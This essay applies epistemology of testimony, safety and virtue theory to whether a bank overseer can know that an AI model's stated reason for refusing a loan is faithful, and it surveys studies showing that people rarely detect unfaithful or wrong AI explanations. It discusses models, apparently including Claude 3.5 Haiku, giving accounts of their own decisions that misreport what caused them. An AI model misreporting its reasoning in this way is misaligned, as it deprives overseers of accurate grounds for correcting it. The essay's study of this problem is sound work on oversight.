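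Both can happen with AI explanations. If debt settled Ana's refusal by a wide margin, no small variation of *this case* contains an unfaithful explanation, however common they are at the bank. Now suppose a much better model gives only one unfaithful explanation in 1,000, but its decision on Ana's application could go either way. If the bank ran the model on her application 100 times, debt would cause the refusal in 60 runs and the postcode in 40, with the same explanation each time. Ana could easily have received an unfaithful explanation, even though this model rarely gives them.

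The two measures converge if opening a different file counts as a small change. When the bank hands out debt refusals at random, Ana could easily have received any of the 2,000, and about 70% of the explanations she could easily have seen are unfaithful. When a colleague sends her only the refusals with very large debts, the figure is about 2%, although the model and its overall record are the same. Premise 2 is therefore partly a claim about how the bank distributes its files. Neither an audit of the model nor repeated runs on one application could establish the premise alone.

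### Local, regional and global environments

In *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Twin Earth* (2014), Kallestrup and Pritchard use a thought experiment to argue that ability alone cannot explain knowledge and that we also need a condition against luck. The thought experiment relies on a distinction between three kinds of environment, which Broncano-Berrocal sets out. A person's local environment is where she actually forms the belief, her regional environment is where she could easily have been at about that time, and her global environment is where she typically forms beliefs of that kind.

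The thought experiment involves two physically identical people who know no chemistry. One lives on Earth, and the other on a planet where some regions contain a different substance that looks and feels just like water. Both usually deal with real water, and both are dealing with it now, but the second person is in a region where she could easily have come across the substitute. Kallestrup and Pritchard hold that only the person on Earth has knowledge, although both use the same ability equally well.

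Kallestrup, in *From Epistemic Anti-Individualism to Epistemic Humility*, gives a version with speakers that is closer to Ana's case. A woman has learned to tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones in a community where most people are reliable. Without realising it, she is now in a community where third parties make sure she mostly meets unreliable speakers who seem competent. She happens to meet a reliable one and believes what he tells her. Kallestrup says her belief isn't knowledge, because it is unsafe.

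| Environment | Henry | Ana in version A |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A real barn | An accurate explanation |
| Regional | Many façades | Debt refusals with mostly unfaithful explanations |
| Global | Ordinary countryside with real barns | Depends on what she has read before |

Ana's global environment depends on her career. If she spent ten years reviewing refusals by human loan officers, who usually gave their real reasons, and the bank introduced the model last month, she is like Henry, because her habit of reading worked well until recently. But if she has only ever read this model's explanations, her habit was never reliable.

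This matters most to philosophers who think that Henry knows. Fricker is inclined to agree with them, but only if the façades are a freakish exception. Someone who had grown up among façades and still couldn't tell them from barns would have no ability to recognise barns. Fricker also imagines going on holiday to a place where a different species looks just like the robins in her garden. At first she is still a good judge of robins, but she is in the wrong place. If she stayed without learning the difference, she would gradually stop being a judge of them. The same could happen to Ana. The longer she works with the model, the weaker the case for treating its unfaithful explanations as bad luck in unusual surroundings.

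### One witness who is sometimes honest

Henry's barn and the façades are different objects, but the same model wrote all the explanations in Ana's pile. So her case may be more like listening to one witness who is sometimes honest than like meeting an honest witness in a crowd of liars.

In a review of Sanford Goldberg's *Anti-Individualism*, Adler discusses the case of a man in a room full of liars who happens to ask the only reliable person there. Goldberg denies that the man gains knowledge, just as most philosophers deny that Henry does. Adler thinks testimony may be different, because a person could know what a speaker told him without knowing that the speaker was as reliable as he seemed. If he was right to trust that speaker in particular, it is not obvious why the liars nearby should matter. Adler leaves this open. His suggestion would help Ana only a little, because she is asking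 whether the source is as it appears. It would be strange if she could find out that an explanation is accurate just by believing it and then noticing that it agrees with what she believes.

In Fricker's main example, the only witness is Maud, who often stays late at the office and is also having an affair. Whenever she comes home late, she tells her husband, Cyril, that she was working. She has always been honest until now, she lies very well, and he suspects nothing. Fricker thinks that on the nights when Maud was working, Cyril learns this from her, although she could easily have been lying and he would still have believed her. Fricker's verdict is the same if Maud is nearly always with her lover, which is closer to Ana's case, though she finds it easier there to deny that Cyril knows.

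This verdict is surprising, because Fricker shows how much Cyril would need to meet the safety condition. If knowledge requires that he could not easily have been wrong, he needs a way to filter out all the false statements he could easily hear, and he has none. She explains the verdict by saying that a speaker who knows something can pass that knowledge on, however lucky the listener was to hear it. She compares Cyril to someone who arrives at the chemist's in time to get his medicine only because, unknown to him, it is open late that day.

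The explanation works only if the speaker has knowledge to pass on. Fricker is most willing to grant knowledge to someone who happens to ask the one reliable informant among many bad ones, and least willing when the informant is right only by chance. Maud knows where she has been every night, but Ana's model may have no comparable knowledge of how it reached its decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the addition method taught in school instead of the one it used. If Ana's model likewise gives the sort of reason loan officers usually give, without drawing on any record of what caused its decision, it is more like the informant who is right by chance. Evidence that it keeps such a record and used it to write this explanation would make the comparison with Maud much stronger.

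The other files are also harder to dismiss because they come from the same source. The 1,400 misreported refusals are part of the track record of the model Ana is relying on, whereas a façade doesn't reflect badly on whoever built Henry's barn. Someone could answer that the model is effectively a different source when debts are very large, like the mechanic when he is talking about cars. But this wouldn't solve the generality problem, because we would still have to decide which of the model's explanations count as coming from the same source.

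### Whether the model's workings belong to Ana's method

Most reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified only by processes in the believer's own mind, as Malmgren explains in a review of Goldberg's *Relying on Others*. Goldberg defends a version of reliabilism in which, when someone believes what she is told, the processes that led the speaker to say it are part of the process that produced her belief, not just part of her surroundings. If the speaker's processes are unreliable, her belief may be unjustified, however carefully she listened.

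One of Goldberg's arguments compares testimony with memory and inference. A belief from testimony is only as good as the testimony, just as a conclusion is only as good as its premises. In another argument, a speaker glimpses a familiar object in poor light and correctly reports what it is, but the glimpse falls just short of the reliability that knowledge requires. Goldberg holds that her listener doesn't know either. Since no strange accident made the belief true, he concludes that the listener lacks justification, and that the fault lies in the speaker's mind.

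If Goldberg is right and his view extends to AI, Ana is worse off than the argument about her suggests. The process behind her belief would run from the model writing the text to her accepting it, and for debt refusals that process gives a true belief only 30% of the time. Her belief would then be unjustified, and not just a matter of bad luck, even in version A, where she has done nothing careless.

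Malmgren objects that it seems natural to think a person's justification depends on how *she* deals with the information she receives, and that there is no similar reason to include how other people deal with theirs. She also doubts the comparison with inference, because premises are beliefs, which can be justified or unjustified, whereas statements can't be either. The view may also include too much. If Malmgren sees someone running at full speed from a beach and concludes that a tsunami is coming, the reliability of her belief depends on what is going on in the runner's mind, even though the runner hasn't told her anything. Finally, she has no firm intuition that the listener in Goldberg's borderline case lacks knowledge.

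These are good objections to Goldberg's account of justification, particularly if justification is supposed to show whether Ana has been responsible. They are less damaging if we want to know how often the bank will end up with false beliefs about its own decisions, because the model's errors affect that frequency whether or not we count the model as part of Ana's method. But Goldberg's view doesn't solve the generality problem, because the longer process also belongs to types that are 30%, 70% and 98% reliable.

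### Safe beliefs from unsafe statements

A related debate concerns whether a listener's belief can be safe when the speaker could easily have said something false. If so, Ana might know that her explanation is accurate even though the model could easily have written the same explanation when it was inaccurate. Madison, in *On The Possibility of Knowledge Through Unsafe Testimony*, traces the debate from an example Goldberg published in 2005. Every morning Frank throws away his leftover milk but puts the empty carton back in the fridge until noon. Today he forgot to empty it. His sister Mary sees the carton and tells her son, Sonny, that there is milk in the fridge. She is right, but if she had been wrong, as she easily could have been, Frank was in the room and would have corrected her. Goldberg concludes that Mary's statement is unsafe but Sonny's belief is safe.

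Jennifer Lackey replies that when Sonny first forms his belief, he has only Mary's word for it, so the belief is unsafe. She argues that if Frank's silence then makes the belief safe, it no longer depends on testimony alone. Madison adds that if Frank's presence protects Sonny from error, it protects Mary's statement too, because she would have withdrawn it as soon as Frank corrected her.

Goldberg's second example, from 2007, is about a baseball fan named Ralph. When the newspaper reports that his team has won, he says so confidently. When it reports a loss, he can't accept it and still says they won, but noticeably less confidently. Joan knows this and believes him only when he sounds sure. Madison answers that Joan is relying on Ralph's tone and what she knows about him, as well as his words. Ralph's confident statement is also safe, since it comes from a reliable newspaper.

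Charlie Pelling agrees that both of Goldberg's examples fail but offers one that he thinks succeeds. Farmer Fred hears a rustle in the bushes, jumps to the conclusion that it is Randy and shouts that Randy is trespassing on his land. The rustle could easily have been an animal, but it is Randy, who hears Fred and believes him. From where Fred is standing, his land extends much further than his voice carries, so anyone who can hear him is on it. Pelling concludes that Randy has a safe belief from an unsafe statement. Madison replies that if the belief rests on Fred's words alone, it is unsafe, because Fred could easily have shouted them from another part of his land and Randy could have heard them from outside it. The belief is safe only if its basis also includes where the two men are standing and how far Fred's voice carries. Madison thinks a speaker's words can never make a belief safe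 unless the listener's surroundings are also favourable.

Pelling and Madison therefore disagree about whether Fred's words alone can give Randy a safe belief. On either account, though, the surroundings can help protect a listener from error, which is useful for oversight. Suppose the bank's software sent Ana only the refusals with very large debts. The model would still write the same text whatever caused its decision, so the text itself would be no safer than before. But nearly every explanation she received would be true, just as only people on Fred's land can hear him shout from where he is standing.

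A colleague could also play Frank's part by testing each explanation and removing the unfaithful ones before Ana saw them. Lackey's point about timing applies, because a colleague who tested them only after Ana had formed her belief would be too late to make that belief safe. Fricker describes an extreme form of this protection, in which a guardian angel stops someone from ever accepting a false statement. Even a person who believes everything she hears is then reliable. Fricker still thinks such a person is poorly equipped, because she would be easy to fool if the angel left. Ana has no such protection in version A, so nothing in this debate makes her belief safe.

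### If the model is an instrument

Goldberg's and Fricker's accounts both start from people telling each other things, and it isn't clear that a language model tells Ana anything in that sense. We could instead treat its explanations as readings from an instrument, as we naturally do with a heat-map or a SHAP score. Computational reliabilism takes a similar approach, basing trust in a computer's results on the reliability of the process that produced them.

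Fricker's defence of Cyril becomes much harder to apply. She suggests that people have an informal list of approved ways of getting knowledge, such as perception, memory and testimony, because they think these are generally reliable. On this view, which she calls Approved-List Reliabilism, a normal use of an approved method gives knowledge even in unusually bad surroundings. The view also covers instruments, provided they are accurate, so someone can learn the time from the only accurate clock among many bad ones. Testimony is on the list because people think human speakers are generally reliable, which doesn't establish that a model's accounts of its own decisions are reliable, even if they count as testimony. If the model is treated as an instrument, people need separate grounds for thinking it reliable.

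An instrument is informative only if its readings change with the thing it measures. Ana's model writes about debt whether debt or the postcode caused the refusal. Debt did cause this refusal, but Ana can't learn that from the explanation, just as a driver can't tell which fault she has from a warning light that comes on for two different faults. This reason to doubt Ana's knowledge is much simpler than any that a theory of testimony provides, and it doesn't depend on whether the model has a mind.

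The instrument view also makes it easier to include the model in Ana's method. Fricker allows that glasses can be part of how a short-sighted person sees, and suggests that the same might be true of a lie detector that someone always used. If Ana never reviews a refusal without the model's explanation, the model's errors are also errors of her method. We can say this without accepting Goldberg's claim about other people's minds.

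But instruments often have a range in which they work well, and this gives Ana a legitimate way to use the 98% figure. A kitchen scale that is useless for a pinch of salt may still weigh a bag of flour accurately. If someone tested the model and found that its explanations about debt were accurate above a certain level, Ana could rely on them there and ignore them elsewhere. She would have to be careful when the developer updated the model, though, because the same model makes the decisions and writes the explanations. An update could change both, and the old range might no longer apply.

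## Whether overseers can tell faithful explanations apart, and whether ability is enough

Premise 3 of the argument about Ana is that she could not have told the unfaithful explanations apart from the accurate one. This is true by stipulation in her story, because the model writes the same kind of text whatever caused the refusal. Real overseers might be in her position because nothing in the texts distinguishes the faithful explanations, in which case no amount of skill would help, or because they miss a difference that they might learn to see.

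A direct test of whether overseers can tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones would be easy to design. Researchers could rerun a model's refused loan applications with a different postcode to find out which refusals the postcode decided, then ask experienced loan officers to judge which explanations are faithful without seeing the results. Experiments on readers have mostly tested instead whether they notice that an explanation contains false statements or supports a wrong answer.

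### Reading causes off the text

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) came closer in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* by testing whether people can tell which sentences in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. Two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solved 15 school-level maths problems. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the reasoning and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. They switched off the randomness in the models' choice of words so that only the deletion could cause a change.

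Each of 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered 50 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they read the reasoning up to a target sentence and had to pick which one of four marked earlier sentences had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. They averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background and frequent users of AI did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help.

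The participants were not choosing at random, though, since on half of the questions at least 50% of them picked the same answer. That answer was right only 40% of the time. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. Their normal way of reading seems to have led them to the wrong sentence in Qwen-3's reasoning, although with so few questions per model, the low score may partly reflect which questions the researchers happened to use.

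In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." When the researchers deleted it, the model moved on to something else. The sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, seems the natural choice, but the model wrote much the same target without it, presumably because the figure is also in the original question.

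The same question shows why the result is only indirect evidence for premise 3. A sentence can change what a model writes next without changing its answer, and an important step can seem to have no effect if the same information appears elsewhere. Someone could fail most of these questions and still correctly believe that the model multiplied 3 by 3 by 60. Levy and colleagues describe recognising such links as necessary for understanding the model's process from its text, but they did not ask anyone to sort faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Ana's question also differs from theirs, because she wants to know whether debt caused the refusal, not which sentence led to which. But both questions are about causes, and these readers were very poor at identifying causes from the text.

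Part of the difficulty may be that a model doesn't use its reasoning text the way a reader does. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still gave accurate answers.

A finding by Sharma and colleagues is closer to Ana's situation, since she reads one explanation at a time. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who saw a language model's response by itself found it equally trustworthy whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful. But they were rating their trust, not looking for unfaithfulness, and people who knew what to look for might have done better.

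### Noticing wrong content

Most of the other experiments are about wrong content. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, along with a suggested finding from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Some X-rays came with a written explanation, some with a saliency map, some with both and some with neither. When the suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with a written explanation than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points lower than with both. Yet they preferred the written explanations and thought the system with saliency maps was less accurate than the one with text, although all the versions were equally accurate.

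Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this correctness from faithfulness, because an explanation can describe a patient's lungs correctly and still misreport what the system relied on. The experiment therefore tests whether clinicians can spot a wrong finding. Good clinical information sometimes made that harder. When the finding was wrong but the written explanation was comparatively sound, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the system than with no explanation.

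Palod and colleagues ran a similar test with a reasoning model and harder material. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged whether an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong, so the third column below can be calculated from the other two.

| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
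|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided arguments helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't fully support this, because the full reasoning led people to accept many more correct answers and hardly any more wrong ones, and it improved accuracy as much as the two-sided arguments did. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of six or seven points could easily be chance. The experiment also doesn't test whether people can spot unfaithful reasoning, because a participant could correctly reject a wrong answer after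 reading a faithful record of how the model went wrong.

People are better at spotting a fault when it is in the text itself. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral judgement about a pictured scene and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They had left some explanations unedited and edited others to skip an important step, contradict themselves or mention something that wasn't in the scene.

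| Explanation | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% |
| Skips an important step | 39.4% |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% |
| Mentions something invented | 66.3% |

A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error. Readers who agreed with the model's verdict were also less likely to report one, though their agreement may not have been the cause. This is a bad sign for an overseer like Ana, to whom the refusals have always looked sensible.

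The skipped steps are the most relevant to her, because her model's explanation leaves out the postcode. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common fault in unedited explanations from six models. But the omissions in their study left a gap in the argument that a careful reader could find by comparing the text with the picture. The explanation about debt has no such gap, because the applicant's debts are high and high debts are a good reason to refuse a loan. Readers would presumably catch fewer than 39.4% of omissions like that. Like the clinical experiment, this one is about flaws in the text, since nobody checked whether even the clean explanations matched the model's actual reasons.

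*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) is less relevant to faithfulness than the word "deceptive" suggests. In the experiment, 589 people rated the truth of 20 statements on a five-point scale, before and after feedback from an AI system. Some people received only a verdict of true or false, while others also received an explanation. Everyone received some wrong feedback. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's minds more than honest ones did, but they were less persuasive when their logic was faulty, so readers were sensitive to at least one kind of flaw.

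Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive if it argues that a true statement is false or that a false one is true. They produced honest and deceptive explanations by having GPT-3 continue openings such as "This is FALSE because". Because the researchers chose each verdict, the honest explanations revealed no more about the model's reasons for a verdict than the deceptive ones did. The experiment therefore tests only whether people notice wrong content.

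Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied wrong explanations for right answers. They divided 160 people into four groups and asked them to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group had no help, and another saw only GPT-4o's classification, which was always right. A third group also saw a correct explanation, and the fourth saw an incorrect one, which attributed features of another style to the building's style. The incorrect explanations made people worse at the task while they had the AI's help. These people also did worse afterwards, when they classified new buildings alone, and gave poorer accounts of the three styles.

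The explanations were again wrong in content, because they made false statements about architecture. The later effect matters for oversight because people were also learning from the explanations they used. Someone who reviews a model's refusals for years will form a view of the model's values, and that view could be badly wrong even if every refusal was justified.

The same weakness appears with newer explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies in which people found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who were looking for faults in a model's reasoning, found long reasoning hard to follow. They checked different things, such as the initial plan or signs of repetition, and they also searched the web and compared the text with what they already knew. These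 are sensible ways to check whether a statement is true, but Ana can't find out from a web search whether the postcode decided a refusal.

Indirect evidence therefore makes Premise 3 plausible for real overseers. People catch contradictions and made-up claims fairly often and missing steps less often, but an unfaithful explanation may have none of these faults.

### Knowledge as success through ability

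If premise 3 is true, Ana could easily have been wrong. But philosophers who think of knowledge as success through ability reject premise 1, so they could say she may still know.

Ernest Sosa's version of this view compares believing with archery. Kelp (2014), in *Unreflective Epistemology*, explains that we can ask whether a shot hit the target, whether it was skilful, and whether it hit *because* it was skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back, the shot hits, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a shot "apt" if it succeeds through competence. Belief aims at truth as a shot aims at a target, so a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa holds that apt belief is knowledge.

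Competence in this sense is a disposition to succeed, and it includes more than skill. An archer must also be in a fit condition (awake and sober, for instance) and in a suitable situation, with enough light and no abnormal wind. She keeps her skill in the dark, but a hit in the dark is not apt. The definition doesn't require the good conditions to be secure, so her shot can still be apt even if the light could have failed at any moment.

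Henry meets all these requirements. His eyesight is good, he is alert, the light is fine and the thing in front of him is a barn. Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, therefore says that someone in Henry's position knows "at the animal level" that he is looking at a barn. William Lycan and John Turri also resist the usual verdict that Henry lacks knowledge. In *Sosa's Virtue Epistemology*, Jonathan Kvanvig notes that granting Henry an apt belief might seem to doom Sosa's theory, but that Sosa thinks the usual verdict is mistaken. Sosa doesn't grant knowledge in Gettier's own examples. In his view, Smith lacks even animal knowledge because he is right about the ten coins only by accident.

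Examples of other achievements support Sosa. Kelp describes an archer who happens to choose the only target on the range that hasn't been sabotaged, and a chef who picks up the only salt shaker that hasn't been filled with sugar. Both still succeed through skill, the archer in hitting the target and the chef in making a good omelette. If knowledge is also a kind of success through ability, Henry seems to deserve the same credit.

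Sosa adds a second grade of knowledge to explain why so many people deny that Henry knows. Reflective knowledge requires an apt belief that one's first belief is apt, or roughly, knowing that one knows. People normally trust their eyes by default, and Sosa accepts this as a competent way of judging whether they can see properly, but only where there would be some sign if they couldn't. Among the façades there would be no sign, and Henry would have trusted his eyes just as readily in front of a fake, so he has animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. Sosa says the same about a man who looks at a red surface in white light when a hidden joker could just as easily have shown him a white surface in red light.

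Kelp thinks that Henry does not know, but doubts that the second grade can explain why. He imagines a district where all the façades are blue and a notice at each end of the road tells drivers this. Vandals have wrecked the notice at one end, so a driver who enters there learns about the façades only as he leaves. Intuitively, the warning he is bound to get later doesn't give him knowledge when he first sees a real barn. Kelp concludes that the signs must be available when the person forms the belief. By the same reasoning, an audit that reaches Ana next month cannot improve what she knows today. Even *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, a later defence of Sosa's two grades, acknowledges that few philosophers have adopted them.

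### Two requirements instead of one

Duncan Pritchard agrees that Henry succeeds through ability but denies that he knows. In his view, knowledge has two separate requirements: the belief must come from the person's ability, and it must be safe. Henry's belief meets only the first. Other beliefs meet only the second. In Fricker's example, a guardian angel stops someone from ever accepting a false statement, so the person's beliefs are safe, but because of the angel rather than the person's ability.

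On this view, knowledge works differently from other achievements. The archer on the sabotaged range deserves credit for her shot without any protection from bad luck, so Pritchard has to explain why Henry needs such protection to have knowledge. John Greco avoids the problem by keeping a single requirement and denying that Henry has the ability to recognise barns while he is among façades. Kelp objects that this treats Henry and the archer differently for no good reason. He also compares Henry with a man who mistakes a disguised dog for a sheep while a real sheep stands hidden behind it. That man still has his ability to recognise sheep, so Greco may have to rank him above Henry, even though Henry has seen a real barn.

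Goldman's requirement that a person be able to tell the truth apart from the relevant alternatives is hard for Ana to meet, because most of the files around her contain unfaithful explanations. *Perceptual Knowledge and Relevant Alternatives* (Carter and Pritchard, 2016) distinguishes between being able to tell two possibilities apart and having evidence that merely favours one over the other. A visitor to an ordinary zoo may be unable to tell a zebra from a cleverly disguised mule by looking, but her general knowledge of how zoos operate still favours the zebra.

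Their account is about perception, but the distinction applies to Ana too. A general reason for confidence, such as the bank's good reputation, might favour the view that her explanation is accurate, but it would not enable her to tell that explanation from the others.

### Henry's competence and Ana's

On Pritchard's view, Ana fails the safety requirement whatever her abilities are. The best case that she has knowledge relies on the ability view, and it works only if she has the relevant ability.

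Nobody doubts that Henry can recognize barns, since he could demonstrate it in any ordinary district. He had this ability before he reached the façades, so it makes sense to say that he used it on the one real barn.

It is hard to say where Ana could give a similar demonstration. If every explanation in a department were faithful, she would always be right, but so would someone who believed everything they read. She would have to show her ability where faithful and unfaithful explanations both occur, and there she accepts both. Like the readers in Park and colleagues' experiment, she can spot some errors in what a text says, but that is a different ability from telling whether an explanation is faithful.

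The scores in Levy and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how little ability might be involved. Suppose that readers either see the causal link or guess among the four options, and let k be the share of questions on which they see it. Their expected score is then

k + (1 − k) × 0.25.

A score of 29% makes k about 5%. On this simple model, fewer than one in five of readers' correct answers came from ability, and the rest came from guessing. The model is crude because participants' errors were not random. But it shows why a correct judgement from someone who performs near chance is usually not apt, because it usually doesn't result from competence.

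Ana has a better defence on Sosa's account than this suggests. His list of suitable situations includes good light for seeing colours and, for learning from other people, testimony that is truthful, "as testimony normally is". Ana could say that her competence is for learning from explanations, and that a situation is suitable for it when the explanation is faithful. Since the explanation in this file is faithful, her competence would then be complete and her belief apt, even if the next file would have fooled her.

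But if any condition can count as part of the situation, the defence works for everyone. Pat, who believes whatever is on the cards she draws from a hat, could claim a competence for which the suitable situation is one where the card is true. To exclude her, the situation has to be normal for that way of forming beliefs, as daylight is for sight. People's truthfulness may well be normal, as Sosa says, but at Ana's bank a faithful explanation of a debt refusal is the exception.

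Ana is most like Henry if she came to the model after years of reading refusals written by human loan officers. A defender of the ability view could then say that she, like Henry, brought a real competence with her, and that this time it succeeded. But the comparison is strained. The real barn affects Henry's eyes exactly as barns at home do. A loan officer's account, however, is trustworthy because the officer made the decision and usually remembers why. Ana needs to find out, among other things, whether the model's text has any comparable connection to its decision.

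So people who disagree about Henry can agree that Ana does not know. Those who require safety will say she could too easily have been wrong. Those who require only ability should also deny that she knows, unless someone can identify an ability that made her right. Even then, she would lack reflective knowledge, because an unfaithful explanation would have given her no sign that anything was wrong.

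### Choosing a source, or learning one

An overseer like Ana might be good at deciding which models to rely on, and for which tasks, even if she can't tell whether a particular explanation is accurate. Similarly, a nurse can't tell from a thermometer's display whether the reading is right. But if she chose a good thermometer and replaces it when it starts to drift, she deserves some credit for her true beliefs about her patients' temperatures.

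This could be a real competence, and it would not require Ana to see anything in the text. But in version A, the bank chose the model, and it did not choose well for this purpose, because most of the model's explanations for debt refusals are unfaithful. Suppose another bank tested several models and bought one whose explanations were almost always faithful. An overseer there could plausibly learn from an explanation why the model refused a loan, much as people learn the time from clocks that others maintain, though most of the credit would go to the people who tested the models.

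The choice of model may also affect how well people can follow its reasoning. Participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment scored only 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but that was nearly twice their score on Qwen-3's. Their education and experience made no detectable difference, so a bank might gain more from a model whose reasoning is easier to follow than from better-qualified reviewers.

Ana might instead claim to have learned how this particular model behaves. Sosa thinks it plausible that chicken-sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, know which is which without being able to explain how. An overseer might have a similar knack. But unlike a trainee chicken-sexer, who can find out which chicks she got wrong, Ana never finds out which refusals the postcode decided. She could read thousands of explanations over ten years without learning whether she was right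 to believe any of them.

Practice of that kind probably doesn't help. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, people who were familiar with reasoning text did no better than people who weren't. Practice may also do harm, since participants who studied buildings with Spitzer and colleagues' incorrect explanations were worse at recognising architectural styles afterwards.

Training with feedback is more promising. Someone could rerun old applications with different postcodes, show Ana the original explanations and tell her after each guess whether debt had really decided the case. If faithful explanations differ from unfaithful ones, she might learn to tell them apart, as Sam learned to tell Judy from Trudy. Her belief about a new file could then be apt, even if she didn't know what she was responding to. If the model writes the same text whether or not debt decided the case, she will never improve.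 Even if she does improve, the bank will have to keep testing her, because an update to the model could remove whatever she had learned to notice, and she would feel just as sure.

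## What changes when the overseer knows that many explanations are unfaithful

Henry doesn't know that there are façades in the district. A professional overseer may well know that many explanations are unfaithful, because auditors and researchers publish what they find. In version B, Ana has read an audit reporting that the postcode caused most refusals of this kind, whatever reason the explanation gave. She then opens the same file as in version A, reads the same accurate explanation and still believes it.

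In *What is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) describes a man in much the same position as Ana. Jones's parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his apparent memories of that time are almost all mistaken. They made this up, but Jones has excellent reason to trust them. He keeps believing his memories, which are genuine. Goldman thinks these beliefs are not justified. Unlike the parents' story, Ana's audit is accurate. It misleads her only about this file, because this file is one of the exceptions.

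### Opposing a belief and undercutting it

In philosophy, a defeater is information that removes or weakens a person's justification for a belief. John Pollock distinguished two kinds, which Graham and Lyons restate in simpler terms in *The Structure of Defeat*. An opposing (or "rebutting") defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the person's grounds for the belief are inadequate.

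Carol sees what looks like an apple, but when she picks it up, it feels like polished stone. She now has an opposing defeater, a reason to think it isn't an apple. Alice sees a car accident as she leaves an appointment with a reliable optometrist, who has wrongly told her that her eyesight is almost useless. His report is an undercutting defeater because it gives her a reason to stop trusting her eyes, but no reason to think that there was no accident.

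Ana would have an opposing defeater if she reran the application with another postcode and the model approved it. The audit is more like the optometrist's report. It contains nothing about this applicant, but it shows that the model's explanations mention debt whether or not debt decided the case, so this explanation is poor evidence of why the model rejected the application.

Because the audit's finding applies to *most* refusals, it is also some evidence against her belief. If 70% of explanations like this one are unfaithful, she has some reason to think that this one is too. At 50%, the audit would undercut her belief without supporting the opposite one. Even at 70%, she should suspend judgement rather than conclude that the postcode decided this refusal, since that conclusion would be wrong three times in ten. Graham and Lyons say that David should also suspend judgement when he is indoors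 and one caller tells him that it is raining while another tells him that it isn't, because he has no reason to trust either caller over the other.

Ana might reply that she can sense which explanations are accurate, but she has reason to doubt that sense too. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) discusses a similar case. A pilot correctly calculates from her dials that she has enough fuel. Flight control then warns her that at her altitude she is at risk of hypoxia, which would ruin her calculations without her noticing. The warning has nothing to do with the fuel or the dials, but it gives her a reason to doubt her own reasoning. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, readers did little better than chance at picking out which sentences had influenced others. That result should make Ana doubt her own sense of which explanations are accurate, in addition to the doubt the audit already casts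 on the model's text.

### Why reliabilists find this difficult

It seems obvious that ignoring the audit makes Ana's belief unjustified, but reliabilists have trouble explaining why. *Reliabilism and Defeat* gives the example of Una and Bianca, who measure the temperature on Mars with a reliable thermometer and believe the reading. Bianca then takes a second reading, gets a different temperature, and ignores it. Her belief now seems unjustified, unlike Una's. Yet both women formed their beliefs in the same way and would be wrong in the same circumstances.

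Ana's way of forming beliefs may never have been reliable, so a different case shows this difficulty more clearly. Suppose Ben does the same job at a bank whose model gives explanations that are almost always faithful, and the few unfaithful ones never reach him. He then reads an audit that, because of a mistake in the analysis, reports that most of the explanations are unfaithful, and he ignores it. The explanations are as accurate as before, so if only reliability matters, his beliefs are still justified.

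A reliabilist could describe Ben's process differently. He used to read explanations and believe them, but now he believes them while ignoring evidence against them, and people who do that are often wrong. Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, doubts that this works. People would ordinarily say that someone who ignores a warning about the lighting still believes what she does because she sees it. The warning may also have had no effect on her belief, so it is hard to count the warning as part of the process that produced the belief. Reliabilists already had trouble choosing the right description of a process, which is known as the generality problem, and this reply makes that choice harder.

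*Reliabilism and Defeat* is more sympathetic to the reply but points out an awkward consequence. If ignored evidence *against* a belief can make the process worse, ignored evidence *for* it should be able to make the process better. Someone who holds a belief for a bad reason would then become justified in holding it after receiving excellent evidence for it, even if they ignored that evidence. The paper argues that reliabilists can avoid this result only by using two separate notions of similarity between beliefs.

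### What she could have worked out

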